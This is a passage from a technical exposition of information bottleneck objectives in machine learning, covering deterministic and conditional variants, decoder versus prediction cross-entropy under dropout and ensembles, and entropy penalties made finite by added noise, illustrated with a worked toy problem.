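Alternatively, we can leave $H[Z]$ whole, replace $I[Y;Z]$ with $H[Y] - H[Y\mid Z]$ and divide by $\beta$. This gives

$$H[Y\mid Z] + \frac{1}{\beta} H[Z].$$

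The weights differ because $H[Z]$ includes the information about the label and $H[Z\mid Y]$ doesn't. At $\beta = 2$, they are 1/2 and 1.

The compression term is now the reverse decoder uncertainty, which the diagram splits into two areas:

$$H[Z\mid Y] = I[X;Z\mid Y] + H[Z\mid X].$$

The deterministic bottleneck penalises redundant information, as the other objectives do, but it also penalises randomness in the encoder. This extra penalty is the only difference, so the objectives give the same score when the encoder isn't random.

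The choice of objective matters for the noisy encoder that was best under the original objective at $\beta = 2$. This encoder sends 5.4% of inputs to the wrong value, which adds 0.210 nats of randomness. It scores $-0.082$ under the original objective but 0.129 under the deterministic one, worse than both clean merging at $-0.043$ and the constant encoder at 0.

The two objectives differ most plainly on a representation that ignores the input and flips a coin. The original objective gives it the same score as a constant, because neither preserves any information about the input, while the deterministic objective adds a penalty of 0.693 nats. Strouse and Schwab observed this in experiments on random joint distributions with 256 inputs and 32 labels. When $\beta$ was small, the original algorithm tended to spread every input evenly over all the available values, which left the representation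 with more entropy than the input. The two methods performed almost equally well by the original measure, but the original method did much worse by the deterministic one, and careful initialisation closed only part of the gap. Their deterministic algorithm also converged two to five times faster, although they tested it only on synthetic data.

To derive that algorithm, they introduced a family of objectives that joins the two:

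$$H[Z] - \alpha H[Z\mid X] - \beta I[Y;Z].$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the original bottleneck. The optimal encoder satisfies

$$p(z\mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left[\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Bigl(\ln p(z) - \beta D\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\bigr)\Bigr)\right].$$

As $\alpha$ shrinks, the exponential magnifies the differences between the brackets, until each input goes entirely to the value of $Z$ with the largest bracket. The term $\ln p(z)$ gives more weight to values that are already common, so large clusters gain inputs and small ones tend to disappear. For the four inputs at $\beta = 2$, iterating from clean merging gives an error rate of 5.4% when $\alpha = 1$, 0.09% when $\alpha = 1/2$, and zero in the limit.

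Strouse and Schwab noted that the limit of these solutions need not solve the limiting problem, though they expected it to. A direct argument shows that hard assignments are optimal. The deterministic objective is a concave function of the encoder's probabilities, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed probabilities, where every probability is 0 or 1.

This makes the toy problem easy to solve in full. The constant encoder is optimal when $\beta$ is below about 1.88, and clean merging is optimal above that. The original objective also has intermediate solutions from $\beta = 1.56$ upwards, but they are all noisy, so none of them is optimal here.

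### Why the weight must exceed one

The proof divides by $\beta - 1$, the weight on the decoder uncertainty, and so assumes that $\beta$ is above 1. If the weight were negative, minimising the objective would favour representations that make the label harder to predict. A constant representation would then be optimal, because it maximises the decoder uncertainty and contains no redundant information.

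When the trade-off coefficient is exactly 1, the decoder uncertainty drops out, leaving only the redundant information in the original objective and only the reverse decoder uncertainty in the deterministic one. A constant encoder brings both to zero, so neither objective rules out arbitrarily bad predictions.

A value above 1 does not guarantee a useful solution, since the thresholds in the toy problem are higher than 1. Between 1 and the threshold, the canonical form is still correct, but its compression weight is so large that the best solution keeps no label information.

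### The entropy distance

At $\beta = 2$ the canonical form of the deterministic bottleneck is

$$H[Y\mid Z] + H[Z\mid Y].$$

David MacKay described this quantity in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* as the entropy distance between two variables. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is a true distance: it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero exactly when each variable determines the other. If a representation is at distance zero from the label, the two correspond one to one, and the decoder only has to map each representation value to its label.

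In the toy problem, clean merging is 0.650 nats from the label, the constant encoder is 0.693 away, and keeping all four inputs apart gives 1.343. No representation can reach zero, because the label uncertainty alone contributes 0.325. If the annotators were unanimous, clean merging would be at distance zero. The other two encoders would tie at 0.693, the constant one because it leaves the label undetermined and the other because it separates inputs that share a label.

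Kirsch and colleagues used the distance to show what $\beta$ does in general. If we rescale the deterministic objective so that its two weights add up to 2, it becomes

$$\left(2-\frac{2}{\beta}\right)H[Y\mid Z] + \frac{2}{\beta}\,H[Z\mid Y].$$

At $\beta = 10$ the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, so the objective penalizes a failure to predict the label nine times as heavily as an unnecessary distinction. The original bottleneck has one more term, $-\frac{2}{\beta}H[Z\mid X]$, which rewards randomness in the encoder.

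### Comparing weights across papers

Copying a weight from one paper into another paper's formula can reverse the weight's effect. For example, a weight of 0.1 in Kolchinsky and colleagues' convention corresponds to $\beta = 10$, which is mild compression. Using 0.1 as $\beta$ in the original formula makes the constant encoder optimal.

| Objective | Original form | Canonical form (minimised) | Meaning of the weight |
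|---|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck (Tishby and colleagues) | Minimise $I[X;Z]-\beta I[Y;Z]$ | $H[Y\mid Z]+\frac{1}{\beta-1}I[X;Z\mid Y]$ | Value of a nat about the label; larger means less compression |
| The same, as Kolchinsky and colleagues write it | Maximise $I[Y;Z]-b\,I[X;Z]$ | $H[Y\mid Z]+\frac{b}{1-b}I[X;Z\mid Y]$ | $b = 1/\beta$; larger means more compression |
| Conditional entropy bottleneck (Fischer) | Minimise $I[X;Z\mid Y]-c\,I[Y;Z]$ | $H[Y\mid Z]+\frac{1}{c}I[X;Z\mid Y]$ | $c=\beta-1$; larger means less compression |
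| Deterministic bottleneck (Strouse and Schwab) | Minimise $H[Z]-\beta I[Y;Z]$ | $H[Y\mid Z]+\frac{1}{\beta-1}H[Z\mid Y]$, or $H[Y\mid Z]+\frac{1}{\beta}H[Z]$ | Value of a nat about the label; larger means less compression |
| Entropy distance (MacKay) | $H[Y\mid Z]+H[Z\mid Y]$ | The same | No weight; equals the deterministic bottleneck at $\beta=2$ |

Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Kolchinsky and colleagues write $\beta$ for $b$. Fischer writes $\gamma$ for $c$, while Kirsch and colleagues use $\gamma$ for the weight on a compression penalty, so a larger $\gamma$ means less compression in Fischer's objective but more in theirs.

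### Limits of the equivalence

The canonical forms group objectives by the areas they penalise, whereas *General Information Bottleneck Objectives and their Applications to Machine Learning* (Mukherjee, 2019) groups them by the constraint each came from. Every objective in this family has the form $I_1 - \nu I_2$, where $\nu$ is the multiplier for a limit on $I_2$. The original bottleneck sets a minimum on the information the representation retains about the label. The predictive bottleneck, designed for time series, sets a maximum on the information retained about the past and maximises the information retained about the future. If the past is $X$ and the future is $Y$, the two have the same solutions when the predictive weight is $1/\beta$.

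The constraints matter when the limit is known. An engineer with a fixed memory budget has a different problem from one who needs a required level of prediction, even if both end up on the same curve. Mukherjee points out that in practice nobody knows the limits, so researchers drop them and try several weights. Mukherjee then suggests keeping the weight that gives the lowest score, which is bad advice because scores at different weights are not comparable. Increasing $\beta$ can never raise the minimum of $I[X;Z] - \beta I[Y;Z]$, so this rule always picks the largest $\beta$ tried. In the toy problem, the best score falls from $-0.082$ at $\beta = 2$ to about $-0.42$ at $\beta = 3$.

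Constrained problems can also have solutions that are not optimal at any weight. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) defines the deterministic bottleneck as the search for a function of the input that keeps the most information about the label while its entropy stays below a limit. If the limit is 0.6 nats, clean merging is ruled out because its entropy is 0.693 nats. The best function allowed separates one input from the other three. It has an entropy of 0.562 nats and keeps 0.119 nats of information about the label. This function is never optimal in the weighted version, because at every $\beta$ either the constant function or clean merging scores better.

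The equivalence holds only for exact quantities, which nobody can compute for a large network. Researchers replace them with bounds that use learned distributions, and equal objectives can have unequal bounds. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, compared the usual bounds on the original and conditional forms. If the learned classifier's cross-entropy is $\varepsilon$ nats above the ideal, the bound on the original form is too high by $\beta\varepsilon$ and the bound on the conditional form by only $(\beta-1)\varepsilon$. But the conditional form also needs a model of the representation for each label, and errors in that model can outweigh this advantage, so neither bound is always tighter.

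In earlier experiments, networks trained with the conditional bound had been more accurate and more robust. Geiger and Fischer concluded that a tighter bound was not the reason, because a restricted version of the conditional bound gave better accuracy than the unrestricted version, even though it can't be tighter. They suggested that the bounds add a trained classifier, which the exact objectives lack, and that this classifier favours representations whose label information is easy to extract.

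## Which entropy does cross-entropy training reduce?

The error term in the canonical bottleneck objectives is the decoder uncertainty, $H[Y\mid Z]$. Computing it requires the true probability of each label given the representation, $p(y\mid z)$, which nobody knows for a large network. The network's decoder outputs its own probabilities, $q(y\mid z)$, and Kirsch and colleagues used these to show that the ordinary cross-entropy training loss is an upper bound on the decoder uncertainty. A network with dropout has two cross-entropies, and only one of them bounds $H[Y\mid Z]$.

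### Three parts of the loss

Take a random example, let the encoder produce one representation $z$ of its input, and record the surprise of the true label under the decoder. The average of this surprise is the decoder cross-entropy:

$$H_\theta[Y\mid Z] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid x)}\bigl[-\ln q(y\mid z)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the distribution in its subscript. For any fixed $z$, cross-entropy equals entropy plus divergence, and averaging that identity over $z$ gives

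$$H_\theta[Y\mid Z] = H[Y\mid Z] + D\bigl(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,q(y\mid z)\bigr),$$

where the divergence is now also an average over $z$. It can't be negative, so the loss can't fall below the decoder uncertainty. The decoder uncertainty consists of the label uncertainty and the label information that the encoder lost, so the loss has three parts:

$$H_\theta[Y\mid Z] = H[Y\mid X] + I[X;Y\mid Z] + D\bigl(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,q(y\mid z)\bigr).$$

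The table splits the loss for several encoders and decoders in the toy problem. "Outputs" gives the decoder's probability of label 1 for each of the two values of $Z$; a single number applies to all values.

| Encoder | Outputs | Label uncertainty | Lost by encoder | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four apart | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$ | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.441 |
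| $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$ | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| The same, with 5.4% errors | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.420 |
| $a$ with $c$, $b$ with $d$ | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.693 |

The top and bottom rows have the same loss, so we can't distinguish them by loss alone. In the top row, the representation contains all the information about the label, but the decoder doesn't use it. In the bottom row, the decoder is as good as it can be, but the encoder has discarded the information.

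Training can therefore lower the loss without lowering any entropy. In a network without noise, two different photographs almost never produce exactly the same 256 activations, so the representation identifies the photograph. $H[Y\mid Z]$ then equals $H[Y\mid X]$ even before training starts, and training lowers the loss only by reducing the divergence. The entropy can fall only if different inputs can share a representation, either because the representation has few possible values or because noise makes the representations overlap. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that networks trained with dropout and cross-entropy already minimise $H[Y\mid Z]$. Such training does push down an upper bound on $H[Y\mid Z]$, but the entropy may already have been at its minimum before training.

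### A lower bound on label information

Subtracting the loss from the entropy of the label turns the upper bound into a lower one:

$$I[Y;Z] = H[Y] - H[Y\mid Z] \;\ge\; H[Y] - H_\theta[Y\mid Z].$$

This is the Barber–Agakov bound. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues derived it for a neural decoder in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) and used it to train networks on a bottleneck objective. They cite Agakov's 2004 work for earlier bounds of this kind. For the encoder with 5.4% errors, the bound is $0.693 - 0.420 = 0.273$ nats, and the true value is 0.282.

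Alemi and colleagues then drop the constant $H[Y]$. This doesn't affect training, but the remaining value, $-0.420$ here, is useless as an estimate of the information.

A low value of the bound is also weak evidence that the information is missing. If we give the clean merged encoder a decoder with its two outputs swapped, the loss is 2.083 and the bound is $-1.390$, although the representation still carries 0.368 nats about the label. The bound is tight only if the decoder is good, so Kirsch and colleagues retrained the decoder on the test images, with the encoder fixed, before using the loss to estimate $H[Y\mid Z]$ on those images.

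### Dropout as a random encoder

With dropout, we can write the representation as $z = f_\theta(x,\eta)$, where the mask $\eta$ determines which units are switched off. For a fixed mask, the encoder is a deterministic function of $x$, and drawing a new mask gives a new sample from $p(z\mid x)$. The mask doesn't depend on the label, so $Z$ still depends on the label only through the input, as we assumed.

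A layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ possible masks, and people often describe dropout as training that many networks with shared weights. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, preferred to treat it as a single model with a hidden variable, the mask. The model's prediction for an input is then the average over masks,

$$\bar q(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid x)}\, q(y\mid z),$$

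and its log loss is the prediction cross-entropy:

$$H_\theta[Y\mid X] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\bigl[-\ln \bar q(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The decoder cross-entropy takes the logarithm of each sample's probability and then averages, while the prediction cross-entropy averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If two dropout samples give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their surprises (negative natural logarithms) are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged probability is 0.7, and its surprise is 0.357.

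The order of the two numbers is always the same. Minus the logarithm is a convex function, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. So

$$H_\theta[Y\mid X] \le H_\theta[Y\mid Z].$$

Ma and colleagues proved this for dropout and used it to justify standard dropout training as a tractable approximation to fitting the hidden-variable model. Kirsch and colleagues added that the two losses bound different entropies. The prediction cross-entropy is an upper bound on the label uncertainty, $H[Y\mid X]$, but it can lie below the decoder uncertainty. For example, the encoder with 5.4% errors has an averaged prediction of 0.857 for input $a$, so its prediction cross-entropy is 0.333, while its decoder uncertainty is 0.411. A single noisy sample leaves some doubt about which pair the input came from, but averaging over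 all samples removes that doubt. Bounding the bottleneck's error term therefore requires the decoder cross-entropy.

### How large is the gap?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give a formula for the gap in a setting with the same mathematics. For one example with true label $y$, it is

$$D\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x,y)\bigr), \qquad p_\theta(z\mid x,y) = \frac{p(z\mid x)\,q(y\mid z)}{\bar q(y\mid x)}.$$

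The second distribution gives more weight to samples that predicted the label well. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights change from one half each to $0.9/1.4 = 0.643$ and 0.357. The divergence between the two pairs of weights is 0.043, which is the difference between 0.399 and 0.357, up to rounding.

The gap between the two losses is zero exactly when every sample of $Z$ gives the true label the same probability. Kirsch and colleagues state that equality requires $Z$ to be a deterministic function of the input, which is too strict. The losses are also equal if $Z$ is random but the noise affects only a part of the representation that the decoder ignores.

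Many networks use neither average at test time. Standard dropout switches all the units on and scales the weights to compensate, which gives a single deterministic network. Ma and colleagues call the difference between this network and the true average the inference gap. If dropout acts only on the input to a linear decoder, scaling the weights averages the logits, the numbers that go into the softmax. In the example with two labels, this gives the true label a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of 0.288, lower than both losses. If the other label had been the true one, the surprise would have been 1.386, between the prediction loss of 1.204 and the decoder loss of 1.498. In deeper networks, weight scaling only approximates any average. Ma and colleagues found that penalising the inference gap during training improved results on three image datasets.

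### One sample or several?

Ordinary dropout training draws one mask for each photograph at each step. The surprise under that mask is an unbiased estimate of the decoder cross-entropy, because that cross-entropy averages over masks outside the logarithm. On average, the surprise overestimates the prediction cross-entropy. Training this way therefore minimises the decoder cross-entropy.

Averaging the surprises from several samples still estimates the decoder cross-entropy, with less noise, while averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm moves the estimate towards the prediction cross-entropy. Suppose each mask gives the true label a probability of 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. The expected loss of the averaged probability is 0.399 with one sample, 0.378 with two and 0.367 with four, and it approaches 0.357 as the number of samples grows.

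Some published methods minimise the decoder cross-entropy and others the prediction cross-entropy, usually without discussing the choice. In *Multi-Sample Dropout for Accelerated Training and Better Generalization* (2019), Hiroshi Inoue applies several masks to each input and averages the losses, which gives the decoder cross-entropy. The extra masks add little computation if dropout comes near the end of a deep convolutional network, because only the layers after it need repeating. In shallow networks, training took fewer steps but more time. Kirsch and colleagues note that a 2017 method by Noh and colleagues, which also draws several noise samples, optimises the prediction cross-entropy instead.

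The choice of loss affects how training treats a bad sample. Differentiating the averaged surprise gives every sample equal influence, whereas differentiating the surprise of the averaged probability gives each sample influence in proportion to the probability it assigned to the true label. If two samples assign 0.99 and 0.01, the bad one gets half the influence under the first loss and 1% under the second. The second loss, the prediction cross-entropy, therefore does little to correct a badly wrong sample if another sample is right.

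Alemi and colleagues trained with one sample of $Z$ per image, then made test predictions on MNIST both from one sample and by averaging over 12 samples. Averaging helped at intermediate compression strengths but made little difference near the strength with the lowest error.

### From loss to error rate

The loss also limits how often the network is wrong. Suppose the network draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. Its chance of being right is then the average probability it gives to the true label. That probability is $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the surprise, and by Jensen's inequality again,

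$$P(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-s}\bigr] \;\ge\; e^{-\mathbb{E}[s]} = e^{-H_\theta[Y\mid Z]}.$$

So the error rate is at most $1 - e^{-H_\theta[Y\mid Z]}$. When the loss is small, this bound is close to the loss. For a loss of 0.05, the error rate is at most 4.9%.

In the toy problem, clean merging with the best decoder has a loss of 0.325, and the bound is 0.278. If the network samples a label from its predicted distribution, it is wrong with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, compared with 0.1 if it always names the most likely label, as classifiers normally do.

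The last figure makes the bound look safer than it is. Kirsch and colleagues derived the bound for labels drawn from the predicted probabilities, and it can fail for the most likely label. Suppose there are two labels and the true one always gets a probability of 0.49. The loss is 0.713 and the bound is 0.51, which is the error rate of drawn labels, but the most likely label is wrong every time. However, the most likely label can be wrong only if the true label has a probability of at most one half, and then the surprise is at least 0.693. The error rate of the most likely label is therefore at most the loss divided by 0.693. This second bound is 7.2% for a loss of 0.05 and 47% for the toy problem, which is too loose to be of much use.

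The prediction cross-entropy gives a tighter bound on the error rate of drawn labels. Choosing a mask at random and then drawing a label is equivalent to drawing a label from the averaged prediction, so both losses bound the same error rate and the smaller one is closer to it. For the encoder with 5.4% errors, the prediction cross-entropy gives a bound of about 0.28 and the other loss gives about 0.34, while the actual error rate of drawn labels is 0.21.

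Both bounds apply only to the data we measure the loss on. A network that has memorised its training photographs has a tiny training loss and so a tiny training error, but neither limits its errors on new photographs.

### Testing the two losses

Kirsch and colleagues ran two experiments to see how the losses behave in training. The first used a discrete representation. The encoder assigned each image probabilities over 100 categories, and $Z$ was a category drawn from them. With so few values, one can calculate $p(y\mid z)$ exactly from the training labels and the encoder's probabilities, and from it the decoder uncertainty $H[Y\mid Z]$. A separate small network produced the decoder's 100 by 10 table of probabilities. Using this network trained much better than adjusting the table directly.

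They trained networks to minimise either $H[Y\mid Z]$, the decoder cross-entropy or the prediction cross-entropy, with eight trials of each, and tracked all three on the training data. The two datasets were CIFAR-10 and Permutation-MNIST, in which one fixed shuffle of the pixels removes the visible shapes of the digits.

Minimising the decoder cross-entropy left this upper bound only slightly above the decoder uncertainty. Minimising the prediction cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 left a large gap between the two, which makes sense because that loss doesn't require each category to predict well by itself.

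The losses gave mixed results as training objectives. The decoder cross-entropy did better on Permutation-MNIST, where the prediction cross-entropy barely trained, but the prediction cross-entropy reached lower values on CIFAR-10. Minimising the decoder uncertainty directly did not work very well on CIFAR-10, though those runs started from a learning rate five times lower than usual, which may have contributed to the result. Kirsch and colleagues were surprised by how much the two datasets differed and suspected that researchers had, over the years, selected architectures that train well with cross-entropy.

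The second experiment was closer to ordinary practice. The representation had 100 continuous dimensions and a linear decoder. The randomness came from dropout on MNIST and, on CIFAR-10, from DropConnect, which switches off individual connections. The experiment used 64 samples per image on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, again with eight trials.

This time, on both datasets, networks trained on the decoder cross-entropy had a lower training error and lower values of both losses, including the prediction cross-entropy that the other networks were trained to minimise. The inequality between the losses can't explain this, because no other objective can push the prediction cross-entropy below its own minimum. The decoder cross-entropy must therefore be easier to optimise. Kirsch and colleagues compared only training results here, but they cite Dusenberry and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the decoder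 cross-entropy was easier to optimise and gave better results on new data in a type of Bayesian neural network.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks whose predictions are averaged. It has the same two losses, with members in place of dropout masks. Training the members independently minimises the average of their losses, and training them jointly minimises the loss of their averaged prediction. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares et al., 2023) found that joint training generally does worse, even though the averaged prediction is what people use. The paper's explanation is that the members learn to disagree in ways that cancel out on the training data and don't carry over to new data.

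Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, found a failure that appears even on the training data. They added eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to the frozen language model Qwen3-4B and trained them to answer multiple-choice questions using a weighted average of the two losses. The table gives both losses on the training data after training.

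| Weight on the average member loss | Loss of the averaged prediction | Average member loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (joint training) | 0.2610 | 4.3658 |
| 0.01 | 0.1566 | 0.3840 |
| 0.1 | 0.0199 | 0.0607 |
| 1 (independent training) | 0.0039 | 0.0051 |

Joint training did worst on the quantity it was meant to minimise. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the unequal influence described above. Once one member predicts an example well, the others get almost no signal from it. After another model, Llama 3.2-3B, was trained jointly, three of the eight members gave the same answer to every question in one benchmark, and every member was worse than uniform guessing even though their average predicted well. Any positive weight on the average member loss guarantees each member some influence. On held-out questions, three of the four language models did best with a weight strictly between 0 and 1. Lin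 and colleagues trained each setting only once. The effect is probably milder with dropout, because dropout masks share nearly all their trainable weights, while the adapters share none, so a mask that gets little signal still improves when the others do.

Joint training does not always fail. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) compared the two approaches for ensembles of ten deliberately weak models. Joint training gave clearly higher test accuracy on MNIST and on a toy dataset of spirals. A weak model can't fit all the data alone, so the ensemble gains more from letting each member specialise. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports success with a related loss in decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings, where the network averages logits over several trials. This paper disputes the explanation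 of Jeffares and colleagues, arguing that disagreement doesn't lower the joint loss in itself. If the averaged prediction stays the same, any extra disagreement is offset by an equal worsening of the individual members. On this view, the failures come from the architectures or the difficulty of the optimisation, as the training losses of Lin and colleagues also suggest.

The distinction also matters for tuning. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that the settings that minimize the average member loss on validation data do not necessarily minimize the loss of the whole ensemble.

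### Chains of thought

The same two losses have reappeared in training language models to reason. A model reads a question, writes a chain of thought and then gives an answer. The chain is a random intermediate result, like $Z$, and the reference answer takes the place of the label. Training can reward the log probability of the reference answer after each chain, which corresponds to the decoder cross-entropy. It can also average the answer's probability over several chains before taking the logarithm. Unlike the distribution of dropout masks, the distribution of chains depends on the parameters, so the model must also learn which chains to write.

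Tang and colleagues compared the two on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short answers, using Llama 3.1 models. With four chains per question in both versions, averaging the probabilities first gave noticeably better results. Increasing the number of chains from one to eight helped further, as they expected from a tighter bound.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared rewards more widely and reached a different conclusion. They used two collections of mathematics problems with checkable answers and two collections of long answers that no program can check. Only the plain log probability did well on all four. The averaged version with four chains failed on at least one, as did every other alternative, so its tighter bound on the quantity of interest did not make it a better training signal.

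For measurement, Kwiatkowski and colleagues did average the probabilities over up to 32 chains, since a single chain underestimates the model's log probability. They found that the log-probability reward made the chains shorter at first. On the long answers, the chains stayed very short, and the models did about as well as ones trained to answer with no chain at all. This may be because the reward, by the inequality, penalises variation between chains in the probability of the answer, and a model that writes almost nothing has little room for such variation.

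## How can compression be turned into a training penalty?

Cross-entropy is a training loss for the error term, but the compression term has no familiar equivalent. Computing $H[Y\mid Z]$ requires the probabilities of ten labels given a representation, while computing $H[Z\mid Y]$ or $I[X;Z\mid Y]$ requires the density of the representation itself, over perhaps 256 continuous dimensions. A more basic problem is that the entropy of a continuous variable has no lower limit, so a network can reduce it indefinitely without discarding any information.

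### Entropy without a floor

A variable spread evenly over an interval of length $w$ has entropy $\ln w$. That is 0 for a length of 1 and $-2.303$ for a length of 0.1. More generally, multiplying a $k$-dimensional representation by $s$ changes its entropy by a fixed amount:

$$H[sZ] = H[Z] + k\ln s .$$

A network can therefore divide all its activations by 10, multiply the decoder's weights by 10, and compute the same function. With 256 dimensions, this lowers $H[Z]$ by 589 nats. Each repetition lowers it by another 589 nats, so an objective that penalises $H[Z]$ has no minimum. Mutual information doesn't have this defect, because rescaling $Z$ leaves $I[X;Z]$ unchanged.

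Kirsch and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST with a convolutional encoder, 128 continuous dimensions and a linear decoder. After each of 20 training epochs, they shrank the representation and enlarged the decoder's weights to compensate. The entropy kept falling while the error rate stayed the same, until the activations became so small that floating-point rounding caused mistakes. Because they did the shrinking by hand, the experiment shows that nothing prevents it, but not how quickly an optimiser would do the same.

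Dropout is no protection. It multiplies units by zero or by a constant, so its randomness shrinks along with the activations.

Carelessly mixing discrete and continuous entropies can even produce negative mutual information. Kirsch and colleagues give the example of an input $X$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, with $Z$ equal to $X$ plus the result of a coin flip, 0 or 1. $Z$ determines $X$, so if we set the remaining entropy $H[X\mid Z]$ to zero, as we would for discrete variables, we get a mutual information of $H[X] = -2.303$. But a continuous variable that is known exactly has an entropy of minus infinity, so the mutual information is actually infinite.

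### Adding noise of a fixed size

The remedy is to add noise that the network cannot shrink. If $\hat Z$ is the encoder's output, the decoder receives

$$Z = \hat Z + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian and independent of everything else. Shrinking $\hat Z$ now makes different inputs harder to tell apart. MacKay's 2003 textbook had already proposed noise for continuous communication channels.

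Kirsch and colleagues chose the size of the noise so that its own entropy is zero. A Gaussian with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$, which vanishes at $v = 1/(2\pi e) = 0.0585$, a standard deviation of about 0.242. This zero-entropy noise restores the ordering that holds for discrete representations:

$$I[X;Z\mid Y] \;\le\; H[Z\mid Y] \;\le\; H[Z].$$

The proof starts from $H[Z\mid X]$. Learning $\hat Z$ as well as $X$ can't increase the average entropy, and once $\hat Z$ is known, only the noise remains:

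$$H[Z\mid X] \;\ge\; H[Z\mid X,\hat Z] = H[\epsilon] = 0 .$$

The other two steps follow from the information diagram. The reverse decoder uncertainty is $H[Z\mid Y] = I[X;Z\mid Y] + H[Z\mid X]$, and we have just shown that the last term isn't negative. Likewise, $H[Z] = H[Z\mid Y] + I[Y;Z]$, and mutual information is never negative. So minimising $H[Z\mid Y]$ or $H[Z]$ lowers an upper bound on the redundant information $I[X;Z\mid Y]$.

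If the encoder has no other randomness, then $H[Z\mid X]$ is exactly zero, so $H[Z] = I[X;Z]$ and the original and deterministic bottlenecks coincide. Noise makes neighbouring clusters overlap, so the solutions are not the hard clusters that the deterministic bottleneck produces for discrete data.

Any other Gaussian noise would also work for training, because its entropy adds only a constant to the bounds, which doesn't affect the gradients. Zero entropy is simply a convenient choice.

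When Kirsch and colleagues repeated the MNIST demonstration with this noise, the error rate rose gradually as the entropy approached zero. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the compression penalties described below but without the noise, and concluded that the noise was necessary whether or not the network used dropout. The squared-norm penalty still had a weak effect without the added noise, and they suspect this was because rounding errors acted as noise.

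### From entropy to a sum of squares

We still can't calculate $H[Z]$, since nobody has a formula for the density $p(z)$. But any density $q$ gives an upper bound, for the same reason that cross-entropy bounds the decoder uncertainty:

$$H[Z] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln q(Z)\bigr].$$

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) describes this as the standard bound in neural compression, where $q$ determines how many bits a file takes.

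Let $q$ be a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as $Z$. Then $-\ln q$ is a quadratic function, whose average depends only on the mean and covariance, so the cross-entropy equals the entropy of the Gaussian:

$$H[Z] \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma).$$

Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian therefore has the most entropy. A 256-dimensional covariance matrix has 32,896 separate entries, too many to estimate from a small batch of images. Ignoring the correlations leaves only the variance $v_i$ of each dimension. The bound can only increase, because the joint entropy of several variables never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies:

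$$\tfrac12 \ln\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\, v_i).$$

An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and a variance is at most a mean square. So, writing $N = \mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^2$ for the mean squared norm, we have

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\, v_i) \;\le\; \frac{k}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2\pi e}{k}\,N\right).$$

The last step removes the logarithm. Taking the factor $e$ outside and using $\ln t \le t-1$ with $t = 2\pi N/k$,

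$$\frac{k}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2\pi e}{k}N\right) = \frac{k}{2}\left(\ln\frac{2\pi N}{k} + 1\right) \;\le\; \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{2\pi N}{k} = \pi N .$$

The appendix by Kirsch and colleagues has $-1$ instead of $+1$ in the bracket, which would make the middle expression too small by $k$ nats. Their final result, $H[Z]\le \pi\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert^2$, is correct. It is an equality when $Z$ is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/(2\pi)$ in every dimension.

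The toy problem shows how much each step loosens the bound. Suppose the encoder places $a$ and $b$ at $m$ on a line and $c$ and $d$ at $-m$, then adds zero-entropy noise. The last column applies the variance bound separately to each label's inputs.

| $m$ | $H[Z]$ | Variance bound | $\pi N$ | $H[Z\mid Y]$ | Variance bound within labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
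| 1 | 0.693 | 1.447 | 3.326 | 0.325 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2.119 | 12.750 | 0.325 | 1.621 |

At $m=1$ the two clusters barely overlap, and the entropies match those of clean merging in the discrete problem. Shrinking $m$ to 0.1 now raises the decoder uncertainty from 0.325 to 0.644. The variance bound is nearly exact at $m=0.1$, because two heavily overlapping Gaussians look much like one. Increasing $m$ from 1 to 2 adds no information, but all three bounds still rise, so these penalties discourage distance between clusters as well as information.

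### Three penalties and their weights

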